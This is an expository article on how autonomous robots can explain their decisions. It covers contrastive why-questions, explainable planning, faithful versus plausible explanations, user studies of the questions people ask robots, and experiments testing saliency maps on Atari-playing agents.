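# How autonomous robots can explain their decisions: why-questions, contrastive explanations and symbolic reasoning

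## What it means for a robot to explain a decision

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and selects its own actions, without a person steering each movement. People who work near such robots, repair them, or answer for what they do sometimes need to know why a robot acted as it did. Research on explainable robots tries to provide those answers. It grew out of explainable artificial intelligence, the wider effort to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. Following earlier work by Sakai and Nagai, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) describes explainable AI as concerned mainly with data, while a robot has to explain the actions it takes toward a goal in a place it shares with people.

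Suppose a hospital delivery robot is carrying medicines to a ward. Halfway down a corridor it stops, turns round and drives back. A nurse waiting for the delivery asks why. One kind of system would respond with a saliency map, a heat map over the camera image that marks the parts with the most effect on the output of the robot's neural network. Here it highlights a yellow stand on the floor. Another system would display the goal, which was to bring the medicines to Ward 4. A third would report that a wet-floor stand closed the corridor and that the only other route to the ward runs back past the lifts.

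The report about the closed corridor is the most useful to the nurse because it explains why the robot turned round instead of driving on as the nurse expected. The heat map highlights the stand but doesn't show whether the network took it for an obstacle, a person or a patch of glare, or how that affected the decision to turn round. The stated goal is accurate but doesn't explain the turn, because the robot had the same goal while it was driving forward. The report about the corridor may still be false. A program could write the same sentence afterwards from the picture alone, even if the robot had actually turned back because its battery was low.

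### The unstated "rather than"

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications to find out what AI researchers could learn from them about explanation. Miller takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, and the first finding he lists is that people ask why an event happened instead of something else. The event that happened is called the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind is called the foil. A contrastive question has the form "why A rather than B?", where A is the fact and B is the foil. The questioner may leave B unsaid, as the nurse did.

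A true answer can fail to address what the questioner wanted to know. The standard illustration is a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton, which is apocryphal, as the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* notes. In the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's version, a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is". The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than corner stores.

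The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen made this observation part of a general account. A why-question, in his account, asks why P is the case rather than the other members of a set of alternatives, called the contrast-class, which the context usually supplies. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple, hunger explains why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he chose it over the other fruit in the garden.

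Every event has many causes, so a theory of explanation also has to specify which ones an explanation should mention. Lipton uses the example of a famine in India in *Making a Difference*. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both caused the famine, but each answers only one of these two why-questions.

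Lipton then asks what a cause must do to explain a contrast. He tests the philosopher David Lewis's proposal that an explanation should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979, and Monash had invited him. Suppose Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference, meaning a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Likewise, a stand in the east corridor cannot explain why a robot took the west corridor if an identical stand was in the west corridor too. Lipton admits that his account does not yet settle what counts as a counterpart, or what to say when fact and foil differ in several ways at once.

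Psychologists reached a similar position by studying ordinary reasoning. Hilton (1991) argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every why-question has an implicit "rather than", and that people treat whatever the event and its foil share as background. His example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan. If the foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, the war between the two countries doesn't explain the decision, because it is common to both cases. The risk of nuclear retaliation becomes the explanation when the foil is bombing North Korea in 1951, because that risk was absent in 1945.

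Some of the experimental evidence is indirect, such as a study by Gerstenberg and colleagues, described by Miller, in which participants watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye trackers showed them following the path the ball would have taken. This is good evidence that people imagine alternatives when they judge causes, but it does not show that every why-question has a foil, which is disputed. Lipton says only that many why-questions are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, hold that people ask plain questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something surprises them. A robot that turns round in the middle of a delivery is surprising, so both views would treat most of the questions that matter here as contrastive.

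In practice, an unstated foil makes a why-question harder to answer. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Reading the question as "Why did she open it rather than not open it?" does not help, since answering that question amounts to listing all the causes. Designers therefore have to let the robot ask for the foil or guess it. Identifying the foil correctly makes the robot's task easier, because it only has to explain the difference between two cases. The foil also shows which part of the robot's behaviour the person has not understood.

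A counterfactual question is about what would have happened had something been different, such as whether the robot would have gone on if the stand had not been there. Miller distinguishes a foil, which is a different outcome, from the counterfactual used to identify a cause, which is a situation without that cause. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) connects the two by defining a counterfactual explanation as one that identifies which past events would have brought about the foil. Learning that the robot would have continued down an empty corridor also tells the nurse why it turned back rather than going on.

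### Symbolic models, plans and policies

The reasons a robot can give depend on how it chooses its actions. A symbolic model describes the world in named objects, facts, actions and rules that a program can reason over. For the delivery robot, it might contain the fact that the east corridor connects the lobby to Ward 4, and an action "drive from one place to another" whose preconditions are that the places connect and the way is clear. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) identifies two central components of symbolic reasoning systems: the stored knowledge or problem model, and a general-purpose inference engine that draws conclusions from it.

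A task planner is a program that uses a model of this kind to find a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) gives the general form, in which a transition function, δ: A × S → S × ℝ, takes an action and a state and returns the next state and the cost of the transition. A plan is a list of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that turns the initial state into the goal state, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. A policy is a mapping π: S → A that gives an action for every state the robot might be in, including states that a fixed plan doesn't cover.

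A policy can be a table or a handful of rules. A neural policy is a neural network that turns camera images or other sensor readings into movements. It is hard to explain largely because it involves so many calculations and they aren't labelled with the concepts people use. ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations on a single picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). An engineer could print out all of these as a complete account of the decision, but no line would be labelled "stand" or "corridor".

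Čyras and colleagues argue that being symbolic is hardly enough to make a modern reasoning system explainable. First-generation expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to specialist problems, could display the rules that led to a conclusion but gave little information about their general goals or strategy. When a planner considers thousands of partial routes, a person can read each line of the resulting trace but cannot make sense of the whole.

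### Questions for a planner

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, nevertheless thought planners well placed to explain themselves. By convention a planning model describes what actions are possible and gives no advice on which to choose. Someone who knows the building can check the model without knowing how the planner searches. They set out six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

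- **Why did you do that?** In a long plan, the answer may be that one step makes a later one possible: the robot stopped at reception to collect the card that opens the ward door. In a short plan the questioner can already see such links and more probably means "I would have done something else".
- **Why didn't you do something else?** The planner has to show that a plan containing the alternative has a flaw, or at least that it is no better.
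- **Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?** Here the questioner has named the measure. If the planner minimised time and the questioner cares about energy, pointing that out is a valid answer, provided the plan really is the quicker one.
- **Why can't you do that?** This comes up when the planner finds no plan at all. Turning an exhaustive search that found nothing into a short argument is very hard.
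- **Why do I need to replan now?** The answer identifies something the plan depended on that has turned out to be false.
- **Why do I not need to replan now?** Something looks wrong to the observer, and the answer shows why the plan still holds or why the event was to be expected.

The answer "because it got me closer to the goal" is not enough for any of these, even though many planners do select actions by estimating the remaining distance to the goal. Fox and colleagues reject that answer as a statement of the obvious. People who ask for an explanation want knowledge that they lack and think the system has. The nurse already knows that the robot was trying to reach the ward. The missing knowledge is the state of the corridor or the existence of the other route.

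A useful explanation of an action may have to refer to something that happens much later. Fox and colleagues cite a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The reversal prepared the network for the evening peak, when demand would be too high to allow changes to the configuration. An operator who looked only at the afternoon would have seen no reason for it.

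Chakraborti and colleagues turn this into a demanding standard for success. After the explanation, the questioner should be able to verify that the planner's method would not produce the foil, or that the foil is no better than the chosen plan by cost or some other criterion.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation names what produced the decision, while a plausible one sounds right to the listener. If the robot acted because its battery was low, the story about the wet-floor stand is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of ten billion operations is faithful, but it convinces nobody. Gilpin and colleagues describe a similar tension between completeness, which is how accurately an explanation describes a system's operation, and interpretability, which is how easily a person can follow it. They cite Herman's warning that people favour simpler explanations when rating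 them, so researchers who rely on such ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to raise trust with a simplified description whose limitations the user cannot understand. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if it leads a person to act in some positive way. That looks risky in the hospital corridor, where a nurse who believes the story about the stand will move it, and the robot will turn back again because its battery is low.

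Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a method that played no part in making the decision. Saliency maps are post-hoc, and so are proxy models, which are simpler models that imitate a network. LIME, a well-known proxy method, alters an input in many small ways, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Researchers can then measure how closely the proxy matches the original model. Designers can instead build the reasons into the decision, so that the robot selects its action using the same facts or goals that the explanation later cites.

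Building reasons into the decision process makes faithful explanations easier to achieve but does not guarantee them. A program that reads a planner's log afterwards can report the reasons correctly, while a network that states its reasons before it moves may still move because of something else. Planners raise a subtler difficulty. By Miller's definition, a justification shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. For example, "The other route takes forty seconds longer" may be true of the planner's model even if the search never examined the other route. Such an answer is faithful to the problem the planner was solving but does not describe how the planner solved it. That is probably enough for a nurse, but not for a programmer who suspects a fault in the search.

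The most direct check is an intervention test, in which someone changes the supposed cause, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. For example, they remove the stand and send the robot down the same corridor with the same load and battery charge. If it turns back again, that is evidence against the explanation.

Watching the robot for a month would be weaker evidence, and Marfil and colleagues use Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" to explain why. The lowest rung is P(y | x), the probability of turning back when a stand is present. If the cleaners put out stands in the evening, when batteries are low, stands and turning back would occur together even if the robot ignored stands. The next rung is P(y | do(x)), the probability of turning back when somebody deliberately places a stand there, so that its presence no longer depends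 on the time of day. The top rung concerns whether, in a single case where a stand was present and the robot turned back, it would have gone on without the stand. "Why did I do this instead of that?" belongs on this rung. Nobody can rerun that evening exactly, so an answer has to come from a close repetition, a simulation or a causal model.

An intervention test can also mislead when a second cause would have produced the same result. Miller gives the example of a man whose remote key would have unlocked the car if his wife had not already unlocked it by hand. If the low battery was about to send the robot back anyway, the robot will still turn back when the stand is removed, even though the stand caused it to turn back originally. An experimenter who suspects this has to repeat the test with a full battery.

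### What explanations are for

How faithful and detailed an explanation must be depends on its use. Čyras and colleagues propose judging an explanation's purpose by asking what the listener will do with it. Often the aim is prediction. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations in order to form a stable picture of someone or something, which they can use to predict and control it. A person's picture of how a robot works and what it will do is their mental model of the robot. The nurse needs a mental model good enough to decide whether to wait, move the stand or fetch the medicines on foot. A rough explanation is enough if it leads to the right prediction next time.

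Finding a fault requires more from an explanation. The camera may have misread a shadow, the map may lack a corridor, or the planner may have miscalculated a cost, and each needs a different repair. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore distinguish the end user from the domain designer, who supplies the model of the task, and the algorithm designer, who writes the planner. An explanation of the planner's search is useful mainly to the algorithm designer.

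Marfil and colleagues list determining liability, alongside debugging, among the usual purposes of explaining a robot's plans. If the robot had knocked a patient over as it turned, an investigator would want to know what actually caused the turn, and the foil would probably be whatever a safe robot should have done in that corridor. An explanation that was only plausible could blame the cleaner who left the stand there, when the fault lay with whoever sent the robot out on a low battery.

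## What people ask robots and their planners

Miller's claim that people ask why one thing happened instead of another rests largely on research into how people explain things to each other, so it might not apply to robots. Someone facing an unfamiliar machine may want to know what it is doing, or whether it can also clean windows, before asking why it chose one action over another. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues tested the claim in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) by showing people automatically generated plans and collecting their questions.

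### Questions about three animated plans

The 15 participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid research, and none worked in planning. Each watched three short animations. In the first, a family of five crosses a river under rules about who may sail the boat. In the second, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages, and in the third, a robot arranges objects on a grid. The researchers described each scenario in detail beforehand. Participants watched each video once to become familiar with it, then again while writing down their questions, the moment that prompted each one and any reason they had for asking. They rewatched it until they had no new questions.

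This produced 168 questions: 157 why-questions, 6 what-questions and 5 how-questions. Krarup and colleagues set aside six why-questions that had nothing to do with the plan. One of these asked about a square in the animation that changed from pink to green. They classed the other 151, or 89.9% of the total, as contrastive and local. A local question is about a particular decision in the plan, while a global one is about how the planner or its model works in general. The 151 questions fell into seven types, and the researchers could turn each type into a constraint on the planner.

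| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why is A used in this state, rather than action B? | 35 |
| Why is A missing from the plan, rather than included? | 17 |
| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside a certain time window, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than at least some amount earlier or later? | 6 |
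| Why does A not happen within a certain time window, rather than happening there? | 2 |

The figure of 89.9% is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers' statistical test showed that the numbers of why-, what- and how-questions differed greatly from an even split (χ² = 273.25, p < 0.0001). This shows only that people used the word "why". It is not evidence about foils, many of which the researchers supplied.

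One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. That question has a clear foil, so Krarup and colleagues put it in the group "A rather than B". When a participant mentioned no alternative, they took the foil to be the absence of the action. "Why did the truck go there?" would become "Why did the truck go there, rather than not going?" and join the largest group. Under this rule, no why-question about an action in the plan could have counted against the claim. The resulting foil also does not narrow down the answer, as in Miller's example of the opened door.

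Participants named a replacement action in only 35 questions, but in another 17 they asked about a missing action, which also shows what they had expected. Krarup and colleagues infer from such questions that participants probably had their own plan in mind and compared the planner's with it. That seems right for these 52 questions. The 75 questions about why an action was in the plan are harder to interpret, because some people said the action was unnecessary and others said nothing about an alternative.

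The conditions also favoured why-questions. Krarup and colleagues limited their hypothesis to people who know the planner's model well. Their participants had a full description of the task and could see every move, so they had little reason to ask what was happening. The researchers also mention a project to automate drilling, where users at first asked mainly global questions to check the model, and became more likely to ask about specific actions once they understood and trusted it. For the second and third videos, the instructions limited participants to questions about decisions or actions in the plan. This restriction probably made little difference, because 65 of the 67 questions about the first video, which had no such limit, were also why-questions.

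### People who have seen less ask what happened

Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, found almost the reverse. They showed 20 experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft, working in pairs, a recorded 16-minute match and told them that an AI controlled one side, although both players were human professionals. The pairs had to make sense of the supposed AI's decisions and write down the critical ones. Of the 202 questions they asked aloud, 148 were about what a player had done or the state of the game. Only 21, about 10%, were about why a player had or hadn't done something.

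These participants knew the game well, so unfamiliarity with the rules can't explain the difference. But they had to search a large map to find out what each side was doing, and they missed events that mattered to them. According to Krarup and colleagues, Penney and colleagues reasoned that the most common questions were attempts to uncover this hidden information.

A much larger collection of questions, about household robots, gave a similar result. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,893 questions from 100 people, also through Prolific. They used 15 videos of robots doing chores, such as folding clothes or cooking, and seven written reports, such as a list of what a robot had done while its owner was at work. Each participant saw a random selection of both. The researchers asked for two questions that would require the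 robot to explain the behaviour the participant had just seen, and separately for two more that a robot of this kind should be able to answer.

The first author sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second person independently sorted a sample of 96 and agreed on 79% of them.

| Category | Share of questions | What people wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | which actions, objects, places and quantities were involved |
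| Abilities | 12.6% | what else the robot can do, or whether it can do the task differently |
| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | whether it went well, and how hard it was |
| Why | 9.8% | reasons for actions, omissions and failures |
| State of the environment | 8.1% | the condition or availability of things in the home |
| Time | 6.5% | how long, when and how often |
| How did you know | 6.4% | where the robot's knowledge came from |
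| Mental state | 6.2% | the robot's beliefs, opinions or "emotions" |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | how it would handle difficulties and avoid mistakes |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | how it settled on goals, objects and priorities |
| Future actions | 4.3% | what it will do next, and what still needs doing |
| Technical details | 2.7% | how it works, who controls it, its battery |

Why-questions come fourth. Only 28% of them mention an alternative, so questions with an explicit foil make up less than 3% of the dataset. Part of the gap between this figure and Krarup and colleagues' 89.9% comes from how contrastive questions were counted. If Wachowiak and colleagues had supplied a foil for every why-question without one, nearly all their why-questions would have been contrastive too. But counting foils differently cannot explain why only about a tenth of their questions were why-questions, against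 93% for the animated plans.

The wording of the prompts explains at most part of this. Inviting people to go beyond the scene probably produced extra questions about abilities, but asking for questions that make the robot explain itself should have favoured "why". The boundary between categories is also loose. Wachowiak and colleagues note that a robot could answer some "How did you decide?" questions by citing causes and alternatives. Adding that whole category would raise the share to about 15%.

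What people had seen made a larger difference. Like the StarCraft players, they asked what had happened when they didn't know. Execution details accounted for 36% of the questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, which already showed how the robot did the task. The 76 participants who rated their experience with robots as low also devoted a larger share of their questions to execution details, 23.3% compared with 15.7% for the other 24.

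Most of the information needed to answer such questions isn't in a plan. A plan may show that the robot was to wash the dishes, but not whether they came out clean. *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026), a follow-up to the dataset, therefore attaches records from the robot's other systems, such as navigation, to individual steps of its plan.

Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer their own questions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). After adjustment for differences between participants and between scenes, questions about potential issues had the highest average, 4.01. Examples included what the robot would do if it dropped a piece of clothing and how it detects its mistakes. These questions resemble counterfactual ones, but many concern events that may still happen. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest score, just above the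 3.53 for questions about mental states. The difference between potential issues and why-questions is statistically reliable, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to reasons, since it is less than half a point and every category scored above 3.5.

### Explanations after something goes wrong

The household videos came from public demonstrations of robots. Wachowiak and colleagues would like to add scenes in which a robot makes an error or breaks a social norm, which might well have raised the number of why-questions. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), supports this. The researchers showed 186 people 16 videos and asked whether, and how, the robot should communicate afterwards. The videos, listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, cover success, error, uncertainty,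 inability, suboptimal behaviour, breaches of social norms and unforeseen circumstances.

An explanation of why the robot acted as it did was always among the two highest-rated responses, except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Alternatives such as apologising or asking for help were useful in far fewer situations. In many scenarios people also preferred an explanation to a plain statement of what had happened, according to Wachowiak's summary in STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024). They would have learned little from a plain statement because they had just watched it happen.

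This only loosely fits Van Bouwel and Weber's view that surprise prompts contrastive questions, because participants rated kinds of response and did not say what they had expected the robot to do. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, provide more direct evidence about foils. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots and asked each person to write the explanations they would expect for ten household actions. Only two of the 1,888 coded explanations mentioned an alternative action. In one, the robot had hung up the washing instead of using the tumble dryer, to save money.

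Kopecka and Such discuss this result in relation to Miller's claim, but it is weak evidence against that claim. "The soil was dry" can explain why a robot watered a plant rather than leaving it alone, without mentioning the alternative. The actions were also ordinary chores, which give people little reason to think of alternatives. The result does show that people seldom expect a robot to state the foil.

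### A robot that volunteered the alternative

A robot could spell it out anyway, by adding what it would have done in other circumstances. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, tried this with a robot that spent four days in the entrance hall of a university building, attempting to start conversations. For each person X that its camera detected, the robot calculated

Score(X) = confidence(X) × engagement(X),

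where confidence measures how sure the vision system was that it had detected X's body correctly, and engagement depends on X's distance from the robot and on how far the two were looking at each other. The robot greeted the person with the highest score if that score passed a threshold. Otherwise it made a general greeting to nobody in particular.

To find reasons, a program changed one variable at a time in a causal model of this procedure, recalculated everything that depended on it, and searched for a threshold at which the decision would change. For example, if the robot would still have greeted Person A at any distance under three metres but would have done something else at three metres or more, then "Because Person A was less than three metres away" is a valid reason. These interventions are made in the model, so the reasons are faithful to the robot's rule as long as the model represents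 that rule correctly.

People who walked up to the robot saw a picture on its tablet of the moment it made its last decision. A control group of 30 read only what the robot had tried to do. Another 31 also read a reason, such as that Person A had been looking at the robot. The remaining 31 read the reason and a counterfactual statement, such as that the robot would have approached Person B if Person A had been looking elsewhere. Everyone then had to predict what the robot would do if another person, "Bob", were standing in the scene. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

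The average was 0.06 in the control group, 0.23 among those who read a reason, and 0.03 among those who read both a reason and a counterfactual statement. Love and colleagues report that the reason-only group did significantly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The effects are fragile, since the reason-only group's lead over the control group would have disappeared if three of its members had chosen a wrong answer instead of the right one.

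Love and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have overloaded people, or may have given the false impression that the robot wanted to talk to Person B and had settled for Person A. Another possible reason is that the sentence dealt with an alternative nobody had asked about. The program picked a reason at random when several were valid, and it based the counterfactual on that reason rather than on what the participant had expected. The experiment therefore tested unrequested counterfactuals, and it doesn't show what happens when a robot answers a contrastive question that someone has asked.

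### How far the claim holds

In a pilot study of a planning tool, described in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), users without special training often struggled to formulate questions. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked only a narrow range of questions, so the tool now suggests some. Surveys that require people to write down questions can't reveal this problem, and probably lead to overestimates of how much a robot's users will ask.

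The claim does not describe what people ask robots in general. People who haven't seen what a robot did mostly ask about that, and many want to know what else it can do. The claim fits much better for people who know the task, have watched the robot and expected something different. It remains unclear whether every bare "why?" implies a foil, because Krarup and colleagues supplied the missing foils, while Wachowiak and colleagues counted only those that people stated. A better test would be to ask each person, right after their question, what they had expected the robot to do instead.

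## Saliency maps tested on an agent that plays Breakout

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) describes saliency maps as the most common form of explanation for neural policies that work from images. The heat map that highlighted the yellow stand in the hospital corridor was one example. Researchers have often tested such maps on old video games instead of robots. An experimenter can stop a game, move one object and let the program continue playing, which is much harder to do in a working hospital.

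### Making a saliency map

A neural network that plays a video game takes in the pixels on the screen and produces a score for each possible action, such as moving left or right. The higher an action's score, the more likely the program, or agent, is to take it. The simplest saliency map shows how sensitive one of these scores is to each pixel. If Sₐ(x) is the score of action a for image x, the saliency of pixel i is the gradient

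∂Sₐ / ∂xᵢ,

which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Gradients are quick to calculate, but the maps can be hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, point out that a gradient may correspond to a change that makes no physical sense, producing an image unlike anything in the game.

They therefore blurred one small patch of the screen at a time. For a patch centred on position (i, j), they mixed the original frame I with a blurred copy A(I):

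I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I) ⊙ M(i, j)

Here ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and M(i, j) is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 around it. They then compared the network's scores before and after the blur:

Saliency(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

π(I) is the list of scores for all the actions, so the saliency of a patch is half the sum of the squared changes in those scores. Doing this for every fifth pixel gave a map of the whole screen. They made another map in the same way from the network's estimate of future reward.

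*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes a method by Iyer and colleagues that works with whole objects. A program finds objects such as the ball by comparing parts of the screen with stored templates. It then paints over one object in the background colour and records how the action scores change.

A picture with only two pixels is enough to show what these numbers mean. Suppose the network scores two actions as follows:

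left = 3x₁ + 2x₂

right = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, left scores 4 and right scores 3, so the agent goes left. The gradient of the left score is (3, 2), so x₁ is the more salient pixel. Setting a pixel to 0 can be a crude version of the blur.

| Picture | Left | Right | Action | Saliency of the erased pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | left | – |
| x₁ erased | 1 | 0 | left | ½(3² + 3²) = 9 |
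| x₂ erased | 3 | 3.5 | right | ½(1² + 0.5²) = 0.625 |

Both methods rank x₁ first, the blur method by a wide margin. But the agent still goes left when x₁ is erased, because that pixel adds the same amount to both scores. The agent changes its action only when x₂ is erased.

### The gap in the bricks

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, which disappear when the ball hits them. A good strategy, which strong agents also use, is to dig a tunnel through the wall. The ball can then get behind the wall and score repeatedly as it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the bricks.

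Greydanus and colleagues wanted to know how an agent represents the tunneling strategy. They expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the far left of the wall became salient quite suddenly and stayed salient for about 70 frames. They concluded that the agent switches into or out of a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

The map that lit up in this example was the one for expected reward, not the one for choosing actions, so it doesn't show that the agent aims at the tunnel. The network might predict more points when a gap opens without using the gap to decide where to send the ball.

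Atrey and colleagues restate the popular inference as a hypothesis that an experiment could contradict: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. They recommend stating any claim based on a saliency map this way, by naming the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour.

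### Moving the bricks

To test the claim, they trained their own agent and used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets an experimenter change the game state directly. They shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, including the tunnel. If the bright patch meant that the agent recognised tunnels, the patch should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright.

When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks, the tunnel's saliency weakened on the left and grew on the right. The paddle was on the right of the screen, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained this. They then moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, but the original pattern still didn't return. Mirror images of the scene gave a similar result. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location and that neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle accounted for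 it.

This is good evidence that the bright patch does not show a general ability to recognise tunnels. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at the tunnel, because the experiment measured how the map changed, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always digs in the same place might aim there reliably without having learned anything about tunnels elsewhere. Huber and colleagues add that when a claim based on a map fails in such an experiment, the map may have misrepresented the network, or people may have misread an accurate map.

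Moving the bricks is a different kind of intervention from blurring them. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what changes besides the pixels.

| Intervention | Does the state of the game change? | Does the concept under study change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | no | no | adding visual noise to the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | yes | no | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
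| "Fat-hand" | yes | yes | moving the player's character to a new position |

Most saliency methods rely on distortion. Breakout could never produce a half-blurred screen, so the network's response to one may reveal little about normal play. A semantics-preserving change produces a real game screen and keeps the concept under study, here a tunnel. Research on causes uses the term "fat-hand intervention" for a change that accidentally alters something else that matters, as if the experimenter's hand were too big. Moving the bricks alone risked this because it also changed the distance between the tunnel and the paddle. The same concern applies outside games, for example when researchers remove a traffic cone to test a self-driving car's explanation.

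The choice of distortion can determine whether a saliency map appears to work. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps for a network that classifies breast scans. They removed the most salient patches first and measured how fast the network's confidence fell, with a lower score meaning a faster fall and a better map. When they painted the patches black, the best map scored 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for a random ordering. When they made the network skip the patches altogether, the best map scored 0.336 and a random ordering 0.512.

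### Reading a map in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues also studied Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it may have used the score to track its place in the game, which is so predictable that the agent could use the score to identify its next move.

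The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways. They fixed it at one value, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.274.

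The saliency map correctly highlighted the score as an input that mattered, since changing the score disrupted the agent's play. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score, and it stayed almost the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

Another claim, based on watching the enemies, was that they became more salient as they approached the player, which would make sense if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. One of the five enemies became slightly more salient at close range (r = −0.275), while another showed a weaker tendency the other way (r = 0.119). When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away themselves, no correlation was stronger than 0.063 in either direction.

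### How often researchers check

Researchers often interpreted saliency maps this way, but few tested their interpretations. Among 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about how agents behave. All the claims were about Atari games.

The papers contained 46 claims, all of which treated bright areas of the saliency map as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also included a proposed explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three had further evidence behind them. For one, the evidence was maps from additional runs of the game, and for the other two it came from changing something on the screen to see how the agent responded. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

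Greydanus and colleagues' account of Pong shows why further evidence is needed. Their agent often won with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up this shot, its own paddle was salient but the approaching ball was not. The researchers inferred that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent by performing a precise series of moves. They may be right, but their method blurs only the current frame, and this agent had a memory of earlier ones. It could already have worked out the ball's path from those, and then blurring the ball would have made little difference even if the agent relied on it.

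### Sanity checks on the maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps of image-classifying networks without first interpreting them. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and redrew the map each time. A map that hardly changes after all the learned weights have been replaced cannot explain what the network learned. In another check, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

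Plain gradients and Grad-CAM both passed the two checks. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network to mark broad regions. Guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative values as it traces a score back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures, but those pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in an image without using a trained network. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging a map by eye can be misleading.

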